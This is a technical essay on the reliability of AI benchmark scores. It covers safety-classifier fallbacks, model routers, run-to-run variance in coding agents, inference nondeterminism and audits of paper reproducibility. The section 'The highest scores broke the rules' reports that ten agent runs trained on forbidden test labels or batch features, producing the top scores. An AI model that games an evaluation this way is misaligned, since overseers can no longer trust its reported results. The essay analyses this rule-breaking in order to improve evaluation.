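Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse when Anthropic made it available again in July after the government suspension. BridgeMind, the company behind the BridgeBench coding tests, reran them on the model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) says the rerun showed that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A benchmark score can't establish that two sets of weights are identical, though logs can show which model answered.

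Nine of the twelve debugging tasks reportedly went to Opus and scored zero, yet the reported debugging score was 25.9. If all twelve tasks counted equally and each had a maximum of 100, perfect scores on the other three would give an average of only 25.0. Scoring diverted tasks as zero therefore can't fully explain the result. BridgeMind may have weighted the tasks unequally or given bonus points, or at least one of the diverted tasks may have earned partial credit.

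A score near 25 under this rule is compatible with near-perfect work by Fable on the tasks it was allowed to do, but three tasks are too few to establish that. A model with a true success rate of only 37 percent would pass all three about one time in twenty. The score also doesn't reflect the quality of Opus's nine answers. If they had averaged 60 points and BridgeMind had counted them, the debugging score would have been about 70.

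Another rerun found a much smaller decline. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that Fable's score on the software benchmark APEX-SWE had fallen by roughly 10 points to 54.8 percent, still 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Nearly all the loss was in debugging from production data, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. The score on software integration tasks fell by only 2 points, and the score on professional-services work barely changed.

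Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless debugging requests and sent them to Opus. The pattern across tasks supports this, since a general decline in the model should have affected the other work too. Mercor does not report what share of tasks fell back to Opus or how it scored them. In both reruns, debugging seems to have suffered most, but the difference in the size of the drops may come largely from the scoring rule.

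### A score for the system or for the model

Most customers can't buy Fable without its classifiers, so a score that includes the fallback answers is more useful to them than an estimate of what the model could do without restrictions. Interconnects made this point about Anthropic's own launch table, whose scores were not necessarily the ones the public would get. The refusal rule is also useful to developers who call the API without a fallback and get no answer when the classifiers block a request.

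A researcher who wants to track progress in AI, or estimate what an unrestricted model could do, needs a score for the model itself. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make a very capable model look weak in the areas where Anthropic considered it most dangerous. If Opus's answers are counted instead, an upgrade to Opus could raise Fable's score without any change to Fable.

Artificial Analysis's scores for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam may reflect such a change. They rose from 53 percent in June to 55.5 percent in September, and Artificial Analysis did not explain the difference. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in between, and now uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. Either change could have contributed, as could ordinary variation or a change in the test.

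Anthropic can test both the model, Mythos 5.1, and the restricted product, Fable 5.1. According to paddo, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. The two have the same weights, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so in an unpaired comparison the 5.1-point gap is only about 1.8 times its own standard error.

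paddo calls the lower figure "the score of the model you are allowed". That description fits less well on two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, where Anthropic gave Fable a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. A user of Anthropic's apps would usually have received an answer from Opus, and some of those answers would have been right.

A benchmark's fallback rate also doesn't match any particular user's. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist paying for Fable would mostly get answers from Opus, while a lawyer might never see a switch. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent, according to a chart in The Batch. The combined score on that benchmark is therefore Opus's score, and excluding the diverted tasks would leave no results to average.

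An evaluator who publishes the fallback share and the separate scores lets readers calculate whichever total they need. These figures apply only to the date of the test, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Under the default fallback setting, Anthropic also chooses the second model and can change it. An evaluator can avoid this by specifying the fallback model.

### GPT-5's router

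OpenAI had put several models behind one name in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router between them. OpenAI said the router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models answered instead.

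The formula applies here with f as the share of questions that go to the second model. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as users' preferences, so this share could change, and the score with it, even while both models stayed fixed. A score can change in the same way when a gateway divides questions differently among hosts.

The order of the questions could also affect the score. An evaluator who entered a long benchmark into one ChatGPT account might reach the usage limit partway through, and a smaller model would answer the remaining questions. OpenAI's API avoided this by giving developers direct access to the reasoning models. Scores measured through the API therefore describe a single model rather than what ChatGPT users received under the name GPT-5.

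### Failover to another provider

Anthropic's fallback runs only when a classifier refuses a request. If Fable is overloaded or unavailable, the API returns an error. A gateway can send such requests to another provider's model, but the share of tasks that model answers then depends on when the benchmark ran. If provider A's model scores 80 percent and provider B's scores 60, the same pipeline scores 80 when A answers every task and 75 when an outage diverts a quarter of them to B.

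An outage usually has little to do with a question's subject, unlike a classifier's refusal, so excluding the diverted tasks distorts the score less. Timeouts may still affect long tasks more often. The evaluator can also repeat the diverted tasks once A's model is available again, which is better than any of the three scoring rules if the aim is to measure the pipeline as configured.

Excluding tasks that used the fallback model removes more of the benchmark when each task takes many requests. If a task needs 20 requests and each has an independent 4 percent chance of going to the fallback model, 56 percent of tasks will use it at least once. Excluding these tasks would discard more than half the benchmark, even though the original model handled 96 percent of the requests.

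In a mixed pipeline, one stage can also trigger a fallback in another. Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If Fable is the writer and the searcher returns a page about toxicology, the page may trigger a fallback that has Opus answer a harmless question. Changing the searcher could therefore change how often Fable writes the answers. An evaluator comparing two searchers could not separate out that effect without logging which model answered each call.

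## 584 runs of coding agents: how much identical runs differ

Two runs may get different scores even if a log shows that the same model answered every call. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation in 584 runs of coding agents attempting one task. Among the six systems they studied most closely, scores varied more between repeated runs of a typical system than average scores varied between systems, so comparing two systems on three runs each often ranked the weaker one first. None of the systems was a mixed pipeline, but comparisons of mixed pipelines have to allow for the same kind of variation.

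### The flight-delay task

Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to make predictions from eight facts about each flight, such as its carrier, route and departure time. The agent had up to 40 experiments to improve the training code, using 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 for testing. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the finished program on a holdout of another million flights from 2006, which no agent saw.

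The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and the starting program scored 0.7148. The holdout is so large that the choice of flights adds an error of only about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. Larger differences between runs therefore come from differences in the agents' code.

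The first experiment paired six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes) with six hosted endpoints for open-weight models and ran each pairing three times. Eight more runs used a seventh endpoint before a usage quota prevented any more. The second experiment paired pi, OpenCode and Hermes with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The third ran the same three harnesses 52 times each on the larger GLM-5.3.

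### Six pairings, 52 runs each

The table shows the second experiment's results, leaving out ten runs that broke the task's data rules.

| Harness and model | Runs | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
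| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance between a single run and its pairing's average. The median standard deviation across pairings was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the highest and lowest averages. All the runs in the table beat the starting program, so a single run was enough to show that an agent had helped, but not enough to show which pairing was best.

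Averaging three runs did not solve the problem. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from two harnesses on the same model, the weaker harness came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The lower figure is easy to reproduce. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi's average is 0.0053 higher than OpenCode's, and the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages is:

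√((0.0125² + 0.0096²) / 3) = 0.0091

The true lead is therefore only 0.58 standard errors, and chance reverses a lead of that size about 28 percent of the time.

These figures describe hosted services, not fixed sets of weights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the harness versions and model names but did not record which build of each model the endpoints were serving. The host could have changed its software, load or routing at any time, so the 0.0107 includes the effects of any such changes as well as the models' own randomness. In the third experiment, the first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs had the same average to four decimals, so a lasting change partway through is unlikely. But a host that switched back and forth between two builds could widen the spread without moving the average.

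### How many runs a comparison needs

If each of two systems has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the difference between their averages over n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5 percent level detects a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference δ to pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of runs for each system:

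n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

With σ = 0.0107 and δ = 0.0095, n is about 20. The required number rises with the square of σ/δ, so halving the difference quadruples the runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a slightly rounded version of this rule:

| Difference to detect | Size | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six pairings | 0.0095 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
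| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

Most of these numbers are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the data, and chance tends to exaggerate the widest gap. A team planning a comparison should instead use the smallest difference that would change its decision.

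A benchmark with many tasks averages out some of the variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each system and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A published gain of two or three points could easily be due to chance if each system was run only once.

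The rule also assumes that σ is known, but a few runs give a poor estimate of it. With three runs, the 95 percent interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build web applications, reports a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8, from three runs each. Two equally variable models would show a ratio this large about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence that Fable is more consistent, because the comparison singles out the steadiest of several models tested.

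Some parts of a ranking can be much more certain than others. When *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* resampled the prompts behind a ranking of eight models, the bottom model stayed last in 99 percent of the resamples, but the top model stayed first in only 68 percent. A small benchmark may therefore be good enough to rule out a bad model but not to choose the best one.

### The highest scores broke the rules

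The task's rules allowed agents to train only on the training file and prohibited calculating features from the batch of flights the program had to score. Five of the 312 runs in the second experiment added the labelled 2006 test flights to their training data, and another five calculated features from the batch. These ten runs include the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

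None of these agents saw the holdout. The programs trained on extra flights may be better at predicting delays in 2006, since they had more data from that year. But their scores don't show that the agents were better at the assigned task, because the other runs didn't use that data. A program that uses features of the whole batch has a different problem, because its prediction for a flight can change when the other flights in the batch change.

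A few such runs can also change which harness appears best. Among runs that followed the rules, Hermes ranked second of the three harnesses on both models. When the averages include every run, Hermes ranks first on both, although its leads of 0.0010 and 0.0004 are far too small to mean much.

The researchers used two automated checks to find suspicious code. Claude read the flagged programs and drafted the verdicts, which the researchers published with reasons. The checks could have missed violations that neither was designed to find. The researchers recommend putting the test labels behind a scoring service, so that an agent can get a score for its program but can't train on the labels.

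### Choosing a result without ranking the systems

Repeated attempts were useful even when there were too few to rank the pairings. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team made several attempts with one pairing, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one with the best score on the 2006 test flights. The median holdout score was 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one, and 0.0136 higher with ten. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

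Choosing a program is easier than ranking the pairings because the team can measure each finished program accurately on 100,000 flights. The programs ranked in almost the same order on those flights as on the holdout, with a rank correlation of 0.99. To rank the pairings, the team would have to estimate the average performance of all the programs each pairing might write, and three programs are a very small sample.

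This method requires an accurate and inexpensive test. A team that generates three research reports has to rely on a judge model or human readers, whose errors may be as large as the differences between the reports. The researchers also devised the method after they had scored the runs, so its benefit should be checked on new runs.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a benchmark comparison unfair. The lowest-scoring pairing, pi on GLM-5.3 Flash, had a median best-of-three score of 0.7460. The highest-scoring pairing, pi on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, had a median single-run score of 0.7462. If one team reported its best of three runs with the first pairing and another reported a single run with the second, the two would look almost equal.

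### A better model helped one harness more

Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091. The difference is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is slightly smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, and if each model were run once, GLM-5.3 Flash would score higher 28 percent of the time.

| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gain |
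|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 |
| All runs | 0.7380 | 0.7471 | 0.0091 |

The gain with pi was more than twice the gain with either of the other harnesses. On these averages, pi came last with the smaller, inexpensive model and first with the larger one. A team that chose its harness using the smaller model and upgraded later might therefore end up with the wrong harness.

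The evidence for this interaction is moderate. The researchers had not planned which harnesses to compare, though the result remained significant after they corrected for testing all three pairs. They also tested the finished programs on a million flights from 2007. The larger model's average gain shrank to 0.0027 but was still 3.8 standard errors from zero. The difference between pi's gain and OpenCode's fell from 0.0097 to 0.0023, which could easily be due to chance. Host changes could also have affected the comparison, because the runs on the two models were about a day apart. In the first experiment, where those runs overlapped, the gain was similar, at 0.0075, but much less certain.

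The larger model cost about fifteen times as much per run as the smaller one at list prices. Three attempts with the smaller model produced a median of 0.7473, almost as good as the 0.7482 from one attempt with the larger model, at about a fifth of the cost.

Other studies confirm that the best harness depends on the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Switching harnesses usually changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

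A harness can have a large effect when it solves a specific problem. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's input to 20,480 tokens, then changed the harness to shorten old tool results and intervene when the agent stalled or repeated itself. With the new harness, the model solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43. The change also helped three other models without further tuning.

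### Prompt caching and cost

A coding agent sends its growing transcript back to the model at every step, so the model processes far more text than it generates. In the second flight-delay experiment, the ratio of input to output was about 74 to 1. A prompt cache lets the host reuse its work on the part of a prompt it has already processed, and hosts usually charge much less for those tokens.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash hosted on Ollama Cloud, an average run would have cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code at list prices. The cache supplied 97 to 98 percent of pi's input but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that Claude Code would have cost $0.20 if it had used the cache as well as pi did. By that estimate, poor caching multiplied Claude Code's cost by about nine, and its greater use of tokens accounts for the remaining 2.5-fold difference from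 pi.

The cause is unclear. On the same host, Claude Code got 96 to 97 percent of its input from the cache with the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the problem depended on the combination of harness and model. Costs also varied between identical runs. Three Hermes runs on V4 Flash cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

Token use can also differ greatly between harnesses with similar accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task across three harnesses and two models, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. A mixed pipeline can lose some of its cache savings when it passes a long transcript to another provider, because that provider has not processed the text before. Adding up list prices for separate models could miss this extra cost, so developers should measure the cost of the whole pipeline.

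### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical requests can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score. Ten runs of Qwen3-32B at that setting in one harness scored from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. Temperature zero did not consistently reduce the variation, and it lowered the average for another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in one harness.

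Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation between identical runs to the same rounding differences that keep an archived open-weight model from reproducing every answer word for word. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs a huge number of these additions.

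A server handles requests from many users together in a batch. To keep the chip busy, its software divides the additions differently for large and small batches, which changes their order and therefore the rounding. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so to them the rounding varies unpredictably. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of the processors working in parallel on a chip, but the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time.

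This lab got the 80 different answers that Karvonen and colleagues cite by asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when the same requests were run alone and then alongside other traffic. The two answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest usually diverged almost immediately, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

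Server load can have little effect on accuracy for short questions. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

An agent has more opportunities to go wrong. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2.5 percent chance of a changed result, roughly the rate for those mathematics problems, 40 percent of runs would contain at least one changed result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and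 failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Hosts could prevent this, but doing so would slow their servers. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the lab's method. Gond and colleagues found that a server's total output was 56 percent lower when one of the eleven requests in a batch required repeatable output than when none did.

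Newer methods are faster. Xin and colleagues' system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in two popular serving programs. *CoRun* (2026) describes another method, which pads batches to keep their size constant. *Vosti* (2026) explains that a host has to control its scheduler and cache as well as the arithmetic, because they can also change what the model computes. A customer who only sends requests to a hosted model can't install any of these methods.

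Repeatable output would make debugging and checking results much easier, but it would not make a single run representative. A perfectly repeatable server might reproduce the failed Django attempt every time, and the score would not show that a slightly different prompt might have led to the successful one.

### What to measure in a mixed pipeline

The flight-delay study covers one task and two hosted services, and none of its runs mixed models from different providers. Bjarnason and colleagues also used one model per run. The 0.0107 therefore isn't an estimate for a mixed pipeline, and neither study shows whether mixing providers makes scores more or less variable. A second provider adds another service that can change between runs, but a good checker could reduce the variation by catching the worst drafts.

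Some conclusions should carry over. Each hosted model in a pipeline can introduce variation, and a small change in the planner's output can alter everything the later stages receive. How much a better model helps probably also depends on the harness and the other models. The sample-size rule works for any system if the developer estimates σ from repeated runs of the whole pipeline.

Splitting a task into stages can also cause failures that have little to do with randomness. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had models from three providers write code for a five-step data analysis, with one model per attempt. Gemini Flash 3 always finished when it wrote one program for the whole analysis, but never when it wrote a separate program for each step, because the second program always mishandled a file path. A completion rate that stays at zero has no variation between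 runs, so a small standard deviation doesn't mean that a pipeline works.

To find out which stage causes the variation, a developer can save a stage's output and rerun only the later stages. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend replaying saved inputs and tool results because a fixed random seed can't stop a web page or database from changing. Suppose a pipeline's score has a standard deviation of 3 points in ordinary runs and 2 points, on average, when it reuses saved plans. The total variance is 3 squared, or 9, and the later stages contribute 2 squared, or 4. The planner accounts for the other 5, or 56 percent of the variance. The developer should repeat this with several sets of plans, since one set may be unusually easy or hard to carry out.

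A developer comparing two versions of a pipeline should alternate their runs, so that a change at a host is likely to affect both. Testing whether the benefit of a new planner depends on the executor takes many more runs, because the developer has to compare four versions. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two versions takes 9 runs of each, or 18 in total. Detecting a 2-point difference between the new planner's gains with two executors takes 18 runs of each of the four versions, or 72 in total.

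## Trying to rebuild published results: what audits of papers found

Even with many attempts, a second team may not reproduce a published score if the paper left out a prompt or its code no longer works. Auditors have checked whether a paper contains the information needed to repeat the work, whether its code runs, and whether a rerun returns the same numbers. A paper can pass one check and fail another. If a paper prints every prompt but the provider of the planner model has since retired it, nobody can rerun the pipeline. If the code has a placeholder for the planner model, it may run well with a different model and return a similar score.

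Most of the audited papers lacked some of the information needed to rebuild their results, and few of the results that researchers reran matched the published ones. The only audit covered here that made all three checks reran only OpenAI models. No published audit seems to have done the same for mixed pipelines.

### From 85 papers to five working programs

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 papers that used language models for software engineering, all from two leading 2024 conferences, ICSE and ASE. They included an ASE paper only if it had a badge for its artifacts (the code, data and other files released with a paper), so the sample probably over-represents well-documented work.

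The team tried to rerun only the 69 papers that used OpenAI models. Eighteen of these seemed to have complete artifacts, and five of the 18 ran after repairs. Two of the five reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce.

The team ran each study 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. It then calculated the range containing the middle 95 percent of the rerun scores, and counted a published score as reproducible if it fell within that range. The table gives one example from each study.

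| Task | Measure | Published | Range of reruns | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs | Success rate from Python | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | Score on Python | 16.38 | 14.5 to 15.5 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns | Correct at first attempt | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | Precision | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 | Partly reproduced |
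| Parsing system logs | Grouping accuracy | 0.968 | 0.971 to 0.990 | Partly reproduced |

The translation study had the largest gap, but the cause is unclear. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. If that software had wrongly rejected every program in one of the four target languages, the success rate would have fallen from 79.9 to about 60 percent. That would explain most of the gap, but there is no direct evidence of this.

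The search-pattern paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the released code did not, and the team used the January 2024 version for its rerun. Only 5 of the 26 published values fell within the rerun ranges. The numbers therefore did not carry over to the later version, but the rerun did not test whether they could be reproduced on the original one. The general pattern did carry over, since allowing more attempts still improved the results.

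The code-summary study's results changed more seriously. Its method adds automatically extracted facts about a program to the prompt. In the reruns, the method still beat the baseline slightly on Java, but it now did worse than the baseline on the other two languages, Python and PHP.

### What counts as the same number

Erratic systems pass the 95 percent rule more easily than consistent ones. In the security study, precision in one configuration varied from 50 to 82 percent across 30 runs, so almost any plausible published figure would have counted as reproducible. The log parser was so consistent that a published value of 0.968 fell outside the range by 0.003. Of its 32 published values, 25 fell inside the ranges and most of the others were close. Both systems received the same verdict, but for practical purposes the log parser's results reproduced much better.

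Chance also produces some failures. Suppose that nothing has changed and the published value comes from a single run. If someone sorts it together with n reruns, it is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, and two of those positions are the extremes. The chance that it lies outside all the reruns is therefore:

2 / (n + 1)

With 30 reruns, the chance that a value fails is 6.5 percent, so about two of the log parser's 32 values would have failed even if the system were identical. Chance can't explain the translation result, where the best of 15 reruns reached only 56 percent.

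Angermeir and colleagues found no feature, such as a badge or a fixed model version, that was associated with better reproducibility, but their evidence on versions is weak. Their summary table lists the code-summary study as having fixed its version, but according to their text, neither the paper nor the code gave one. If the text is right, the log-parser study is the only one of the five studies that the table correctly lists as having a fixed version, and its results came closest to being reproduced. One case can't show whether fixing the version helps.

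### Why most papers never reached a rerun

Of the 85 papers, 35 released no code or data and another 15 released too little to reconstruct the experiment. Eight identified their model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Fifty reported their prompts, but only 29 reported the temperature.

The 18 papers that looked usable had other problems, and some had several. Six had missing files, six had problems with software library versions, five had errors in the code and five depended on retired models. Of these common problems, only model retirement was specific to commercial models. The rest are familiar from other software research, and teams could have prevented many of them by testing their releases on a clean computer.

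Badges were a poor guide to whether artifacts worked. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards a "reusable" badge to artifacts that reviewers find complete, well documented and executable. A year later, about half of the artifacts with this badge did not meet its requirements. Most had not changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers had missed problems or the surrounding software had changed. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that badges do not consistently guarantee working code.

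AI agents could make reruns cheaper. *RECLAIM* (2026) had agents try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers and graded each attempt. A failed attempt doesn't show that the claim is wrong, because the agent may be at fault. An agent would not take the same steps on a second attempt, because its output varies and it works on a live machine, but the researchers released records of the runs so that others can repeat the grading.

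### Eight artifacts in 55 pipeline papers

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, checked only whether the information was available, but they studied systems more like mixed pipelines. The 55 papers they audited, from 2022 to 2025, mostly cover systems that retrieve documents before answering, agents that use tools, and chains of prompts. They coded eight artifacts in each paper as present, partial or missing, and counted ambiguous cases as missing.

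| Artifact | Missing (percent of papers) |
|---|---|
| Randomness controls, such as seeds or the number of runs | 75 |
| Intermediate traces, such as plans, tool calls and search results | 61 |
| Judge prompts or criteria | 37 |
| Tool descriptions | 34 |
| Judge model and settings | 27 |
| Generation prompts | Not stated |
| Retrieval corpus or index | Not stated |
| Evaluation protocol | Not stated |

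Missing traces matter particularly in a mixed pipeline. If a paper on the invented pipeline published only its final answers, readers couldn't tell whether the planner misread "Emperor Caesar" or the searcher found the wrong date. The traces would let them find the faulty stage even after every model had been retired.

Pattnayak and Bhatia measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

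κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90 percent of items and would agree on 55 percent by chance, κ is 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78. The paper's overall κ is also 0.78, which researchers usually consider substantial agreement.

The main text implies that two people coded all 55 papers, but the appendix describes double coding for only 20. It lists kappas for seven categories, which average 0.80, not 0.78. Agreement on randomness controls was perfect, but the list omits traces, judge prompts and judge settings, so the 75 percent figure has better support than the 61 percent figure.

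Some of the percentages are also hard to match with the sample of 55 papers. One is 37 percent, but 20 papers would be 36 percent and 21 would be 38. The researchers may have left out papers to which an artifact did not apply, but they don't say so. Among the document-retrieval systems, they coded generation prompts as present in 72 percent of papers, yet named missing generation prompts as the main obstacle in 45 percent. Some papers must be in both groups, because the two figures add up to 117 percent. The broad finding that many papers omit seeds and traces is plausible, but the reported rates are approximate.

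### Two reconstructable papers or none

Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the evaluation set-up of 20 of the papers. They report success in two cases. Their rule was that the paper had to specify the model configuration, prompts, decoding settings (such as temperature), retrieval data and evaluation protocol in full. Their own counts contradict this result:

| Component | Present | Partial | Missing | Papers it blocked |
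|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoding settings | 0 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Generation prompts | 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Evaluation protocol | 4 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Retrieval snapshot | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Tool descriptions | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Randomness controls | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

None of the 20 papers fully specified the base model, the decoding settings or the generation prompts, so the number of successes should be zero under the stated rule.

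The last column suggests that the researchers used a looser rule. Eighteen papers described the base model only partially, but this component blocked only the two papers with no description at all. Randomness controls blocked 16 papers, leaving at most four that could succeed, and other components could have blocked two of those. Two successes are therefore possible if the researchers accepted some partial entries, but their paper gives no rule for deciding which ones.

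The appendix describes three examples, all judged impossible to reconstruct: the document-retrieval system RankRAG, the agent method ReAct and the grading method G-Eval. It doesn't identify the two successes, so the text and the table still can't be reconciled. The result is best reported as zero successes under the stated rule and two under an unstated one.

Neither number means that 90 percent or more of the papers are irreproducible. The researchers used only each paper and its appendix for this test, so a paper with every prompt in its code repository could still fail. They also did not run any of the systems, and a score can be correct even if the paper describes the experiment badly.

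### Counting omissions in larger collections

In the much larger review of AI routing by Mai and colleagues, 75 percent of the reports with experiments gave no repeated runs or other measure of variation. Of all 2,289 reports, 904 (39 percent) stated that their code was available. The share was 49 percent for reports on systems in which a language model assigns work to other agents, but only 24 percent for those on routers that learn while in use. The reviewers did not run the code. An outsider could probably run the code of well under 39 percent of the reports today, since only 5 of the 18 seemingly complete artifacts in the software engineering study worked.

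These rates aren't specific to mixed pipelines. About half the reports concern routing inside a single neural network, and the review excluded fixed pipelines and systems that run every model before merging the answers. It would have left out Microsoft's Critique and the original Mixture-of-Agents.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined published scores instead of papers, combining about 102,000 results from leaderboards and other sources. The collection includes 5,079 results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and 4,975 of them (98 percent) lacked the temperature, the maximum output length or both. In the whole collection, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting.

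The collection has about 13 MMLU-Pro results per model, probably because it counts some subjects separately, so it may count one omission many times. A setting may be in the original report but missing from the leaderboard that the researchers copied. Users can't set the temperature for some newer models, so a blank field may not be an omission. Even the 104 results with both settings may be impossible to repeat, because the check doesn't cover seeds or hardware.

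The collection had results from both the model's developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the required settings, while the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6 percent of them.

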